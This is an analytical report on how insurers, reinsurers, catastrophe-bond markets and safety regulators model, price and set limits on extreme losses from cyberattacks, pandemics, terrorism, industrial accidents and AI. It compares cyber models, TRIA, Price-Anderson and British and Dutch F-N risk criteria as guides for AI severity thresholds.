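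Johansmeyer (2024), in *How Cyber Model Vendors See Their Role*, compares these scenarios with past losses. He counts sixteen major cyber events since 1999, which cost between $800 million and $65 billion each, adjusted for inflation, and about $260 billion in total. The loss in the payments scenario is more than thirteen times that total. A loss that large is still possible, since insurers' worst case for Florida before Hurricane Andrew was also far too low. But the figure depends on a chain of assumptions about how an economy would respond to something that has never happened, and past losses don't support it.

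### How far the cyber models disagree

The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter has run the three longest-established commercial cyber models on the same data several times. Its latest comparison, in *Behind the Firewall* (2025), covers a worldwide cyber insurance market with $16.6 billion in annual premiums.

| Estimated global insured loss | CyberCube | Guidewire Cyence | Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
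| 50-year return period (2% a year) | $24.9 billion | $9.3 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 200-year return period (0.5% a year) | $45.6 billion | $24.1 billion | $20.1 billion |

The highest loss estimate is 3.7 times the lowest at a 50-year return period and 2.3 times the lowest at 200 years. The models differ more on the probability of a fixed amount of harm. CyberCube puts the annual chance of a loss of about $25 billion at 2%, while the other two models put it below 0.5%, a difference of at least a factor of four. For natural catastrophes, Verisk and Swiss Re differ by about a factor of two on how often losses reach $300 billion in a year.

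Carrier Management reported that in the previous comparison, which used 2022 premiums, the estimates ran from $5.5 billion to $24.4 billion at 50 years and from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion at 200 years. So the gap between the lowest and highest estimates has since narrowed a little at 50 years but not at 200.

The cyber models agree more about rarer losses, which is odd. Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber loss models still render a scatterplot, variance runs high* (2023) reported that Guy Carpenter's analysts had expected the reverse, because experience and near misses should settle estimates of the more frequent losses first. The models' agreement on the 1-in-200-year loss is little reason to trust them, since no event that large has happened to check them against.

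Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) found that a company's revenue was the main cause of differences between cyber models, and mattered even more for extreme losses. The models use different methods to estimate the cost of an outage from a company's size.

Expert opinion supplies many of the other inputs. CyberCube and Munich Re's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk* describes a survey of 93 cybersecurity specialists that the two companies ran to fill in assumptions where data were limited or absent. Respondents broadly agreed that a major malware event could affect 25% of the world's systems and completely compromise about 15%, as Araullo (2025) reported in *Ransomware still dominates, but systemic events are harder to model*. They saw no plausible way for such an event to fully compromise more than half of all systems. Experts could be wrong about such limits, as Japanese scientists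 were about the maximum magnitude they had assumed before the Tohoku earthquake. Munich Re, which also helped to build a free, open model of malware losses, reports that the model's results are highly sensitive to the chosen parameters.

Simulated losses can be extreme at long return periods. In one exercise, the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office ran a commercial model 10,000 times for a ransomware attack that spreads through one operating system. It used a portfolio based on 61 American insurers with $4.2 billion in premiums. The portfolio lost nothing at a 50-year return period, $3.3 billion at 100 years and $49.2 billion at 1,000 years. Only ten of the 10,000 simulated years had losses at least as large as that last figure. Treasury compares the scenario with WannaCry, which cost insurers roughly one eight-hundredth as much, though far fewer companies had cyber insurance then.

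The lack of a large real cyber loss is less informative than it seems. *Cygenesis* (2026), from the broker Howden Re, compares cyber losses with bad years for American property insurers. On its cyber loss curve, losses as large relative to premiums as those of 2005, the year of Hurricane Katrina, or 2017, which had three major hurricanes, have a return period of 10 to 18 years. The cyber market has never had a year close to that bad. But even if the curve is right, the chance of a decade without such a year is between 37% and 57%.

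### Trusting severity more than frequency

The sources of the main inputs differ between the three perils.

| Peril | Data | Engineering or epidemiology | Expert opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | Buildings, employees and policy terms at each site | Blast damage and the drift of contaminants | Number of attacks, choice of targets and weapons |
| Pandemics | Past outbreaks, populations and travel | Spread of the disease and resulting deaths | Which pathogens and causes to include |
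| Cyberattacks | Everyday claims, company revenues, use of shared software and cloud providers | How a failure passes between connected systems | Number of major attacks, share of systems hit, length of outages |

Estimates of severity are most reliable when they rest mainly on physics. An insurer can draw a circle around each address it covers and calculate what a bomb of a standard size would cost it there. If a circle contains too much insured property or too many employees, the insurer can stop selling policies inside it. The calculation doesn't depend on an estimate of when or how often bombs will go off.

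Modellers say the proper use of a model with uncertain frequencies is to show an insurer where its losses would accumulate and which of two portfolios is riskier, which it can do even if the return periods are wrong. This justifies using the models to manage exposure, but insurers also use them to set prices, which requires an estimate of frequency. The Federal Insurance Office reports that workers' compensation rates for terrorism are based at least partly on catastrophe models.

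The defence is weaker for cyberattacks, because experts also have to estimate much of the severity. The loss from an attack on a common operating system depends on whether it disables 2% of computers or 25%, and for how long, which modellers can't work out from the laws of physics. Pandemics fall in between. Epidemiologists can calculate the spread of a virus quite well once they know how contagious and how deadly it is, but for a new virus they have to draw both numbers from a distribution.

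Johansmeyer interviewed five people who build or have built cyber models. All five blamed the lack of past catastrophes, and all wanted more data from insurers, who tend not to share their claims. One said the models were "being scapegoated". Another, who had left the business, thought the models' results differed too much and wondered whether anyone understood any part of the risk. The firm that seemed to have won the most trust estimated only the likelihood of certain extreme events, not insured losses, and showed clients every step of its method. Its approach reverses the usual preference for severity over frequency. The trust it won suggests that customers respond to openness as much as to the type of estimate, but doesn't show that the firm's probabilities are right.

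Stephen Clark of Guidewire Cyence is more hopeful in Guy Carpenter's 2025 report. He writes that each year without a major cyber event "tells us something too", so the models are at least improving over time. He is right in principle, but the evidence builds up very slowly, as it did in the quiet hurricane years before 2017. It would take about 70 consecutive years without a $25 billion loss for the evidence to favour an annual chance of such a loss of 0.5% over CyberCube's 2% by three to one. By then, the software, the attackers and the insurance policies would all have changed many times.

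## How do insurers price extreme losses, and when do they stop covering them?

Most policies come up for renewal every year, so insurers must price cyber risk without waiting the 70 years it would take to find out which model is right. They charge the loss they expect, plus a margin in case they are unlucky or their model is wrong, and they decline the risk if no buyer will pay that much.

### Pricing a layer

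Reinsurers usually sell cover in layers. A layer's attachment point is the loss at which it starts to pay, and its limit is the most it will pay. A layer with a $500 million attachment point and a $100 million limit pays nothing for a loss of $450 million, $30 million for a loss of $530 million and $100 million for any loss of $600 million or more. The limit also keeps the layer's expected loss finite, even when the loss has such a heavy tail that its uncapped mean is infinite. The layer's expected loss depends only on the chances of losses reaching the amounts between $500 million and $600 million.

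The basic formula for the price is

premium = expected loss + risk load + expenses

Suppose this layer has a 1% chance each year of a total loss and no chance of a partial one. The expected annual loss is $1 million. A reinsurer that charged only $1 million a year would break even over many centuries, but it might have to pay $100 million in the first year. The standard deviation of its annual loss is $100 million × √(0.01 × 0.99), or just under $10 million, about ten times the expected loss.

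The risk load pays for the capital that backs the contract. If the seller sets aside the full $100 million, and its investors want 3% a year on top of safe interest and expected losses, the load is $3 million. Adding the $1 million expected loss and $0.2 million for expenses gives a premium of $4.2 million. The rate on line is the premium divided by the limit, here 4.2%. The multiple is the premium divided by the expected loss, here 4.2. Some reinsurers instead set the load as a share of the standard deviation of the loss, and a 30% share would give almost the same price.

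A seller with many unrelated layers needs much less capital for each. If a reinsurer has fifty independent layers like this one, the chance of more than three total losses in a year is about 0.16%, so capital of $300 million, or $6 million per layer, covers its losses in more than 199 years out of 200. At 3%, that capital costs $0.18 million per layer, and the premium falls to about $1.4 million. But if one hurricane or one software flaw would trigger all fifty layers, the reinsurer needs $5 billion and the premium goes back up to $4.2 million. Correlation alone triples the premium, since each layer still has a 1% chance of loss.

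### Catastrophe bonds

Most reinsurance prices are private, but catastrophe bonds provide a public record. An insurer sets up a separate company, which sells the bonds and holds the investors' money in safe assets. Investors earn the interest on those assets plus a spread that the insurer pays for the cover. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer takes some or all of the investors' money. *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026* (Evans, 2026) reports that the market passed $66 billion in November.

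GeoVera, an American earthquake insurer, sold two classes of bond in February 2026. The terms come from Artemis' *Veraison Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2026), an entry in a public database of such deals.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to pay at a loss of | $730 million | $550 million |
| Exhausted at a loss of | $1.13 billion | $700 million |
| Modelled annual chance of any payment | 0.9% | 2.87% |
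| Modelled expected loss, as a share of the bond | 0.75% | 2.56% |
| Spread paid to investors | 2.9% | 4.15% |
| Multiple | 3.9 | 1.6 |

Class A has about the same risk and multiple as the invented layer above. Class B is more than three times as risky as Class A but pays less than one and a half times the spread. Across the whole market, riskier bonds tend to pay lower multiples. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) shows that the bond with the highest spread that quarter paid 26% for an expected loss of 13.09%, a multiple of two, while some bonds with expected losses below 1% paid more than ten times their expected loss. A bond ties up the same capital whether its chance of loss is one in ten or one in a thousand. Errors in the model also matter more for rare losses, since adding half a percentage point to a 0.5% probability doubles it.

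### What a price can and can't reveal

The average multiple on new bonds fell from 4.82 in the second quarter of 2023 to 3.14 two years later and 2.29 in the second quarter of 2026. The main cause was a larger supply of capital, rather than a lower risk of earthquakes and hurricanes. Andy Palmer of Swiss Re told Bloomberg that capital had flowed into the market and narrowed spreads, according to Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe-Bond Risk Premia Drop to Rates Last Seen in 2022* (2026). Traditional reinsurance has also become cheaper. Risk & Insurance's *Reinsurance Buyers Gain Pricing Power as Global Capital Hits Record $790 Billion* (2026) reports that risk-adjusted prices for American property catastrophe treaties fell by 15% to 25% at the mid-2026 renewals.

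Price and modelled risk can move in opposite directions. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the average spread across the catastrophe bond market fell from 6.07% to 5.05%, while the average expected loss rose from 2.24% to 2.50%. The figures come from the investment manager Plenum, as reported in *Catastrophe bond market coupon falls 4.5% in August* (Artemis, 2026). Expected loss had risen by about 12%, but treating the spread as a probability would have suggested that disasters had become 17% less likely. By October, spreads were at their lowest since 2017 (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*).

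Prices also jump after disasters. GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, reported that spreads widened after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Two storms are very little evidence of how often hurricanes occur in the long run, but they use up capital and frighten investors. Newcomers pay more too. According to Artemis, insurers that sold their first catastrophe bond in the first half of 2026 paid an average multiple 38% higher than established ones because they had no track record.

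Prices contain some information about probability. Investors who accept a 2.9% spread presumably expect to lose less than 2.9% a year on average, so the spread is an upper limit on their estimate. The limit is loose, because a 12% spread could mean an expected loss of 6% if the spread is twice the expected loss, or 1.2% if it is ten times. Prices can also be used to rank the risk of two layers of the same deal, sold on the same day, with some confidence. But the published expected loss comes from a catastrophe model, built by RMS in GeoVera's case, and investors see it before they bid, so a price close to what the model implies is weak evidence that the model is right.

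### Rules that fix the probability

The European Union's Solvency II rules, which took effect in 2016, require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive the coming year with a probability of 99.5%, which means it must be able to pay for a 1-in-200-year loss. Britain kept this standard after leaving the EU. Switzerland instead bases its requirement on the average loss in the worst 1% of years.

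This choice makes a large difference in the earlier four-event example, where the 200-year loss is $40 billion but the average loss in the worst 1% of years is $92 billion. An insurer that held $40 billion would meet the European standard but be $260 billion short if the $300 billion event occurred.

Solvency rules set a probability, and the severity is then calculated with a model. Most AI frameworks instead set a severity, in figures or words, and don't specify a probability. When the probability is fixed, the dollar amount can change with the evidence. If modellers discover that supershear earthquakes add 10% to the 200-year loss, insurers have to hold more capital, even though the law hasn't changed. Two insurers with very different businesses can also meet the same standard, one with $50 million in capital and the other with $50 billion.

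The result is only as reliable as the model. The three commercial cyber models, for example, give estimates of the 200-year loss that differ by more than a factor of two. A firm that can choose its model has a reason to prefer the one with the lowest estimate, so European insurers need a regulator's approval before they use their own models to set capital. AI catastrophes have no accepted loss curve from which to read a 200-year loss.

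The 1-in-200 figure is a judgement about how many insurer failures the public will tolerate, which officials can at least debate. It is often justified by comparison with the default rate of companies with a middling credit rating. A country with 400 insurers, each exactly at the standard, should expect two failures a year on average. If they all insure the same coast, the country might have none for decades and then dozens in a week. Some institutions aim for a stricter standard. The California Earthquake Authority, which sells most of the state's home earthquake insurance, can pay for a modelled 1-in-395-year event, according to the rating agency KBRA.

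### One event or two

An attachment point can't be applied until both sides agree on what counts as one loss. For natural disasters, reinsurance contracts usually settle this with an hours clause, which counts all the damage a peril causes within a fixed period as one loss. The period is often 72 hours for windstorms and 168 hours for floods, and the insurer normally chooses when the period starts.

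Suppose an insurer has cover for losses above $100 million per event, and a slow storm costs it $40 million, $60 million, $50 million, $30 million and $20 million on five successive days. With a 72-hour clause, the insurer does best by claiming the first three days as one event, which cost $150 million, so it recovers $50 million. The last two days count as a second event, which is too small to recover anything. With a 168-hour clause, the whole $200 million is one event and the insurer recovers $100 million. The longer clause doubles the payment, even though the storm and the $100 million attachment point are the same.

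Policyholders sometimes want a loss counted as two events instead of one. The developer Larry Silverstein leased the World Trade Center seven weeks before September 11, 2001, and had insured it for about $3.5 billion per occurrence. Two aircraft hit the towers 17 minutes apart. The insurers owed up to about $3.5 billion if the attack was one occurrence, and up to about $7 billion if it was two.

Most of the insurers had signed only preliminary agreements, so the courts first had to decide which policy wording applied to each. One form defined an occurrence as all losses due to one cause or "one series of similar causes", and a federal appeals court held that the attacks were a single occurrence under that wording. The other insurers had no definition in force, and in December 2004 a jury decided that the attacks were two occurrences for nine of them. The insurers' total bill was about $4.6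 billion, which depended as much on the policy documents as on the attack.

COVID-19, a slower disaster, led to a similar dispute two decades later. The insurer Covéa paid British nurseries that had closed during the pandemic, then claimed on its property catastrophe reinsurance. Its reinsurer argued that a catastrophe had to be sudden and violent. In 2024, English courts rejected this argument and ruled that the outbreak of the disease could count as a catastrophe. They also held that a nursery's whole loss counted as occurring when it had to close, so the hours clause did not exclude losses from the months that followed.

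California's AI law requires a "single incident" but has neither an hours clause nor wording that combines losses from similar causes. In the earlier example, a model steals $10 from each of 150 million accounts over five months, or about $10 million a day. Under a 72-hour clause, the largest single loss would be about $30 million, far below the state's $1 billion threshold. If losses from similar causes were combined, the thefts would count as one loss of $1.5 billion. Either reading of "single incident" is reasonable, but the second gives a loss fifty times larger.

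### The edge of private cover

*Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026) reports estimates by the broker Aon that reinsurers had a record $800 billion of capital in mid-2026, including $144.5 billion from catastrophe bonds and other outside investors. Reinsurers can't commit all of it to one event, because the same capital must also cover claims from car crashes, lawsuits and hurricanes. The total is also volatile. Aon estimated it at $575 billion at the end of 2022, so a severity threshold set at a fixed share of reinsurance capital would have risen by 39% in under four years without any change in the hazards.

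Insurers often stop covering a risk well before they run out of money to pay claims. Property policies have long excluded war and nuclear accidents, and many insurers added exclusions for infectious disease after 2020. The usual framework for explaining such decisions is the set of eight insurability criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists them as the randomness of losses, the maximum possible loss, the average loss, loss exposure, information asymmetry, the premium, the limits of cover and compatibility with public policy.

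Hurricanes fit most of these criteria well. They strike at random, the insurer knows about as much as the homeowner, and a limit caps the loss. Deliberate attacks are much less random. AI developers know far more about their models' flaws than any insurer does, and no one can put a convincing upper limit on the damage. The criteria help explain why insurers avoid a peril, but they have no scores or cut-offs, so they don't give a number of deaths or dollars at which cover stops.

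### When the government takes the rest

After September 11, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism and insurers began to exclude it. Lenders wouldn't finance large buildings without the cover, and some construction projects stalled. Congress responded in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and commits the government to share very large losses.

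The programme pays only after losses pass several thresholds. The Treasury can't certify an attack as terrorism unless insured losses exceed $5 million. The government pays nothing unless certified losses across the industry exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer also has a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of business the programme covers, and the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and a $700 million loss would bear the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government would pay the other $400 million.

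The programme's cap is $100 billion of losses a year. Above that, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible has to pay, and the act leaves Congress to decide what happens next. The American Academy of Actuaries estimates that a large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack on New York would cause losses of $778 billion, nearly eight times the cap. So even the government backstop would not fully cover the attacks that AI developers describe in their worst scenarios.

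Congress has raised the industry trigger in steps from $5 million to $200 million, to shift more of the risk back to private insurers, but it has left the cap at $100 billion since 2002. If the cap had kept up with consumer prices, it would be about $180 billion. In 2019, Congress extended the programme to the end of 2027, and in 2026 it began considering a further extension. The government charges insurers nothing in advance, though it can recover some of its costs through later surcharges on policyholders. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls the programme "a straight subsidy" and cites evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

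Trout and colleagues prefer the model of the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because electric utilities would not build nuclear power plants without a limit on their liability. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident's cost to the public. The owners of all the country's reactors then share about another $13 billion, which they pay only after an accident. Trout and colleagues describe a third layer of coverage as the government's, but the statute caps the industry's liability at the first two layers and commits Congress only to consider what further compensation is needed.

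The industry layer gives every reactor owner a financial reason to care about the safety of every other reactor. Price-Anderson also contains one of the more precise severity thresholds in American law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can declare an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which stops the companies from using certain legal defences against victims. The event must involve both a substantial release of radiation beyond the site and substantial harm. Harm counts as substantial if, for example, five or more people off the site die or go to hospital within 30 days with clinical signs of radiation injury, or if damage off the site reaches $5 million.

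These criteria specify a place, a time limit and a medical test. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was the most serious accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power, but in 1980 the commission concluded that it had not been an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. A precise threshold can therefore miss an accident that changes an industry if the consequences are mostly political and financial, as they were at Three Mile Island.

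### What insurers cover for AI

Insurers already bear much AI risk, mostly without having priced it. According to Trout and colleagues, by March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (models that act with little human oversight) was in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. The industry calls this silent cover. Most insured losses from the NotPetya cyberattack fell under silent cover, and Lloyd's then told its syndicates to include or exclude cyber losses explicitly.

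Leung and colleagues mapped how far AI insurance has followed the same path. They compared 55 types of AI threat, from fabricated model outputs to malicious instructions hidden in web pages, with 26 insurance items: 14 products or endorsements that offer AI cover, six older kinds of policy, and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each combination as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position, and settled disagreements by discussion.

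Leung and colleagues found that insurers are separating AI risk by peril. Munich Re has insured against declining model performance since 2018, while the specialist Armilla and parts of the Lloyd's market focus on errors and liability. Other insurers are adding exclusions, including standard wording from Verisk for claims that arise from generative AI. Leung and colleagues relied heavily on public marketing to code coverage, so they counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, whatever the contract might pay. They accept that their count of covered threats is therefore an upper limit.

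The threat they consider truly new is the failure of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which thousands of companies build their own products. Three providers account for more than 80% of business use, according to figures cited by Trout and colleagues. A flaw in one of these models could cause losses for a large share of an insurer's customers on the same day, just as one hurricane could cause losses on all fifty layers. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but not "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Trout and colleagues, who include Kalinich, recommend that insurers exclude foundation-model failures from coverage for now.

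Trout and colleagues judge that private insurers and reinsurers could pay, with difficulty, for an AI catastrophe that cost a few tens of billions of dollars. Beyond that, they expect governments to provide most of the cover. Their estimated limit for private cover lies between California's $1 billion threshold and the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's older framework. They also note that insurers use "catastrophic" differently, for losses from roughly hundreds of millions of dollars upwards.

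This limit, in the low tens of billions of dollars, is the nearest thing to an insurance-based severity threshold for AI, but it is a rough judgement by practitioners. A shortage of money can't fully explain it, because insurers paid $107 billion for natural catastrophes in 2025 and still ended the year with plenty of capital. It makes more sense as a guess about how much insurers would risk on a peril they can't model or spread across regions. Better models or more independent software could raise the limit, and a single unexpectedly large loss could lower it, as September 11 did for terrorism.

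Trout and colleagues expect insurance to do little about criminal misuse of AI. They compare it to cybercrime and would leave it largely to the police. Most of the weapons scenarios in the developers' frameworks involve criminal misuse. For accidents and other extreme losses, they suggest combining ordinary insurance with a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, much as nuclear reactor owners do.

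### Catastrophe bonds for AI

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, January 2026) proposes that AI developers sell catastrophe bonds. A developer would pay investors a yearly premium, and the investors' money would pay for the damage if a defined AI catastrophe occurred. Each developer's premium would depend on an independent index of its safety practices.

They multiply an assumed expected loss of 2% a year by a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6, then add the expected loss to get a premium of 10% to 14%. Artemis defines the multiple as the whole spread divided by the expected loss, which would make theirs 5 to 7. That is two to three times the average for new bonds in mid-2026, which seems plausible for a peril without a track record. The assumed 2% is not based on a loss model. If each catastrophe wiped out the whole bond, a 2% expected loss would correspond to one such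 event every 50 years on average.

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the premiums would support $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most half of California's $1 billion threshold. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Insurance would also have little effect on safety at first. A surcharge of four percentage points on $100 million of cover would cost a developer $4 million a year, and Reti and Weil say the leading developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance.

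Reti and Weil argue that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. They may be right, but investors also avoid contracts they don't understand, and they demand higher returns from first-time issuers even on ordinary hurricane bonds. A catastrophe that triggered AI bonds would probably also cause AI shares to crash, whereas the main attraction of hurricane bonds is that their returns have little to do with the stock market. Trout and colleagues add that somebody would still have to pay for an expensive risk assessment before anyone could sell a bond.

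The hardest part is choosing the trigger. Reti and Weil propose three kinds: a court award, a measurable event such as an AI system gaining control of resources above a set amount, or total AI losses across the industry. They accept that courts are slow and that measurable events may be poor signs of a catastrophe. They suggest a combination in which a technical failure would move the money into escrow and a court would later release it.

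A reader of the AI Frontiers newsletter called the essay "a little hand wavy" about triggers. The reader asked what it would mean for an AI to control money held in a fund under a person's name, and how a bond would treat models from several companies working together, or a person who used AI to obtain a biological weapon and then released it. An industry-wide loss total doesn't avoid these questions, because someone still has to decide which losses AI caused. Another reader objected that no courts or markets would be left to settle the claim after the catastrophes people worry about most. This is fair for the extreme cases but doesn't apply to a $5 billion cyberattack.

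Investors have bought bonds on perils other than natural disasters. Pool Re, Britain's government-backed terrorism reinsurer, sold $134.5 million of terrorism bonds in March 2026, according to Artemis' *Q1 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). In 2023, the reinsurer Hannover Re arranged a $13.75 million bond that pays out if a major cloud service is down for long enough. A similar bond could cover outages at an AI provider, since outsiders can time an outage and nobody has to prove why the model acted as it did or who misused it. But as the pandemic bonds showed, a bond with an easily measured trigger may pay late or miss the harm. An outage bond would pay nothing after a biological attack that left every data centre running.

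## How do safety regulators decide how much harm is intolerable?

Insurers can charge more for a risk or decline to cover it, but someone still has to decide whether the public should have to live with it. A loss curve shows only how likely a harm is, so regulators must judge whether it is acceptable. Insurance regulators do this when they require insurers to hold enough capital for all but the worst year in 200, and safety regulators have to make a similar judgement about deaths.

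In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplaces and industrial sites, divides risks into three regions. HSE would normally rule out an activity with an unacceptable risk, whatever its benefits. At the other end, broadly acceptable risks usually need no further action. Risks in between are tolerable if the company has made them "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

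For individuals, HSE sets the upper limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. It considers an annual risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable for both.

Limits on individual risk work badly for accidents that kill many people at once. Suppose 10,000 people live near a chemical plant that has a 1-in-5,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 50 of them. Each resident's annual risk of dying this way is only 1 in a million, at the edge of the broadly acceptable region. The problem is more extreme for worldwide hazards. An event that killed 1,000 random people every year would add only about 1 in 8 million to each person's annual risk. Regulators therefore also limit how often accidents of a given size may happen.

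### From Farmer's curve to F-N curves

Early nuclear regulators drew up a list of accidents that a reactor had to withstand. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer thought the choice of accidents was arbitrary. In 1967 Farmer proposed looking at the whole range of possible accidents, each with its own probability and consequences. He drew a limit line on a graph of probability against the amount of radioactive iodine released. He bent the line to make it stricter for large releases, because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones.

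An F-N curve uses deaths instead of iodine. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows *F*, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people. It is the loss curve of a catastrophe model with deaths in place of dollars. The regulator then draws a limit line on the same graph, usually of the form

*F*(*N*) ≤ *C*/*N*^*α*

*C* is the highest permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death, and *α* sets how steeply the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. Accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer if *α* is 1, and a hundred times rarer if *α* is 2. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online textbook, calls a limit with an *α* of 1 risk-neutral and a limit with an *α* of 2 risk-averse.

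### The British and Dutch limits

HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people applies to a single major industrial site. The figure comes from a decision about Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to several oil and chemical installations. Parliament discussed official estimates of the danger there, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

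Unlike the AI thresholds, the British limit is based on a documented decision about a real place, Canvey. Ministers could have decided differently, but anyone who disagrees with the limit can look up what the ministers accepted.

The criterion is a single point, so setting limits for other numbers of deaths requires a slope. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of hazardous sites and since withdrawn, assumed a slope with *α* = 1. The Dutch line for industrial sites has *C* = 0.001 and *α* = 2, so its limit at 50 deaths is 0.001/50², or 1 in 2.5 million a year.

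| Deaths in one accident | British limit, per year | Dutch limit, per year | Dutch limit stricter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 500 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 10,000 |

The slope also changes which accidents cause most of the deaths. Suppose a site has exactly the maximum permitted frequency of accidents at every size up to 1,000 deaths. Under the British line, accidents would kill an average of 0.075 people a year, and those with ten or more deaths would account for about 74% of that total. Under the Dutch line, the average would be 0.0016, and accidents of that size would account for 12%.

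In practice, the two countries were closer than the table suggests, because neither applied its line rigidly. HSE's guidance records a policy of not enforcing reductions in "purely societally based" risks, where no individual faces a high risk. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de omgevingswet*, from the Dutch public safety institute NIPV, describes the Dutch line as a reference value rather than a hard legal limit. Local authorities could approve a site above the line if they gave reasons. The new Dutch planning law, in force since 2024, replaces this calculated test with zones around each site where fire, explosion or toxic gas could reach people, as NIPV's *Impact van de omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* explains.

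A limit for one site also depends on how many sites there are. TU Delft describes a method that starts from a national allowance for deaths and divides it among all the places where the activity happens:

*C* = (100*β*/(*k*√*n*))²

Here *n* is the number of sites, *k* represents aversion to large accidents, and *β* is smaller for risks that people don't choose and don't benefit from. With *β* = 0.03, *k* = 3 and 1,000 sites, *C* is 0.001, which matches the Dutch line. With ten sites, *C* would be 0.1, so the limit on each site would be a hundred times looser. Anyone setting an AI risk threshold would also have to choose whether to limit the risk from one model, one developer or the whole industry.

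### One large accident or many small ones

Farmer bent his curve because of a belief about public opinion. Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, gives the stronger reason that larger accidents increasingly damage a community's ability to function. A town that loses 1,000 residents in a day may also lose its hospital staff and its main employer, whereas a country that loses 1,000 people in separate car crashes does not. Jongejan also cites evidence that officials give extra weight to large accidents in their decisions.

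The main argument against giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once is that each victim loses as much whether they die alone or with others. Money spent to prevent one rare disaster might save more people if spent on ordinary road safety. The British government has adopted the same value for preventing a death on the road and on the railway, even though rail crashes attract far more attention. HSE's inspectors also moved away from extra weighting after research cast doubt on it, and the guidance was to judge sites mainly by the average number of deaths a year.

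Giving large accidents extra weight seems justified when they do extra harm, but analysts can often count that harm directly. If 1,000 simultaneous injuries overwhelm a region's hospitals and another 200 patients die as a result, those 200 belong in the death toll. Squaring the number of deaths is a cruder way to account for them, and it obscures why large accidents get extra weight.

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that F-N lines also lead to inconsistent and sometimes unreasonable decisions. For example, the British line allows accidents with 100 or more deaths once in 10,000 years. A site fails if its only possible accident would kill 100 people and is expected 1.1 times in 10,000 years. A second site, just below the line at every number of deaths up to 1,000, passes, although it would kill nearly seven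 times as many people on average and could have far worse accidents.

Evans and Verlander preferred to minimise the average harm from all accidents, giving large ones whatever weight society chooses. Jongejan agrees that F-N lines are hard to reconcile with standard decision theory, but still considers them a practical way to balance safety roughly against other interests. He also notes that a large plant might get around the limit by splitting into smaller legal entities.

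### National severity scales

Most F-N limits count only deaths. According to Jongejan, the Swiss criterion also counts injuries, pollution of surface water, groundwater and soil, and damage to property. Switzerland's rules for major accidents date from 1991, after a 1986 fire at a chemical warehouse near Basel sent pesticides into the Rhine and killed fish for hundreds of kilometres. Nobody died in the fire, so an F-N curve that counted only deaths would not have included it.

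The Swiss method converts each kind of damage to a value between 0 and 1. Serious damage starts at 0.3, which corresponds to ten deaths, 100 injuries or about 50 million francs of property damage. The top class, catastrophe, starts at 0.5, or roughly a hundred deaths. The scale treats ten deaths and 50 million francs of damage as equally severe, which implies a rate of about 5 million francs per death.

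Britain's National Risk Register, a public list of the main emergencies the country might face, has five levels of impact. The 2023 edition gives these ranges:

| Impact level | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
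| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The register also covers other effects, such as disruption to essential services. Officials assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and estimate its likelihood separately, over two years for attacks and five years for other emergencies. The register ranks risks for planning and doesn't set a limit on any of them.

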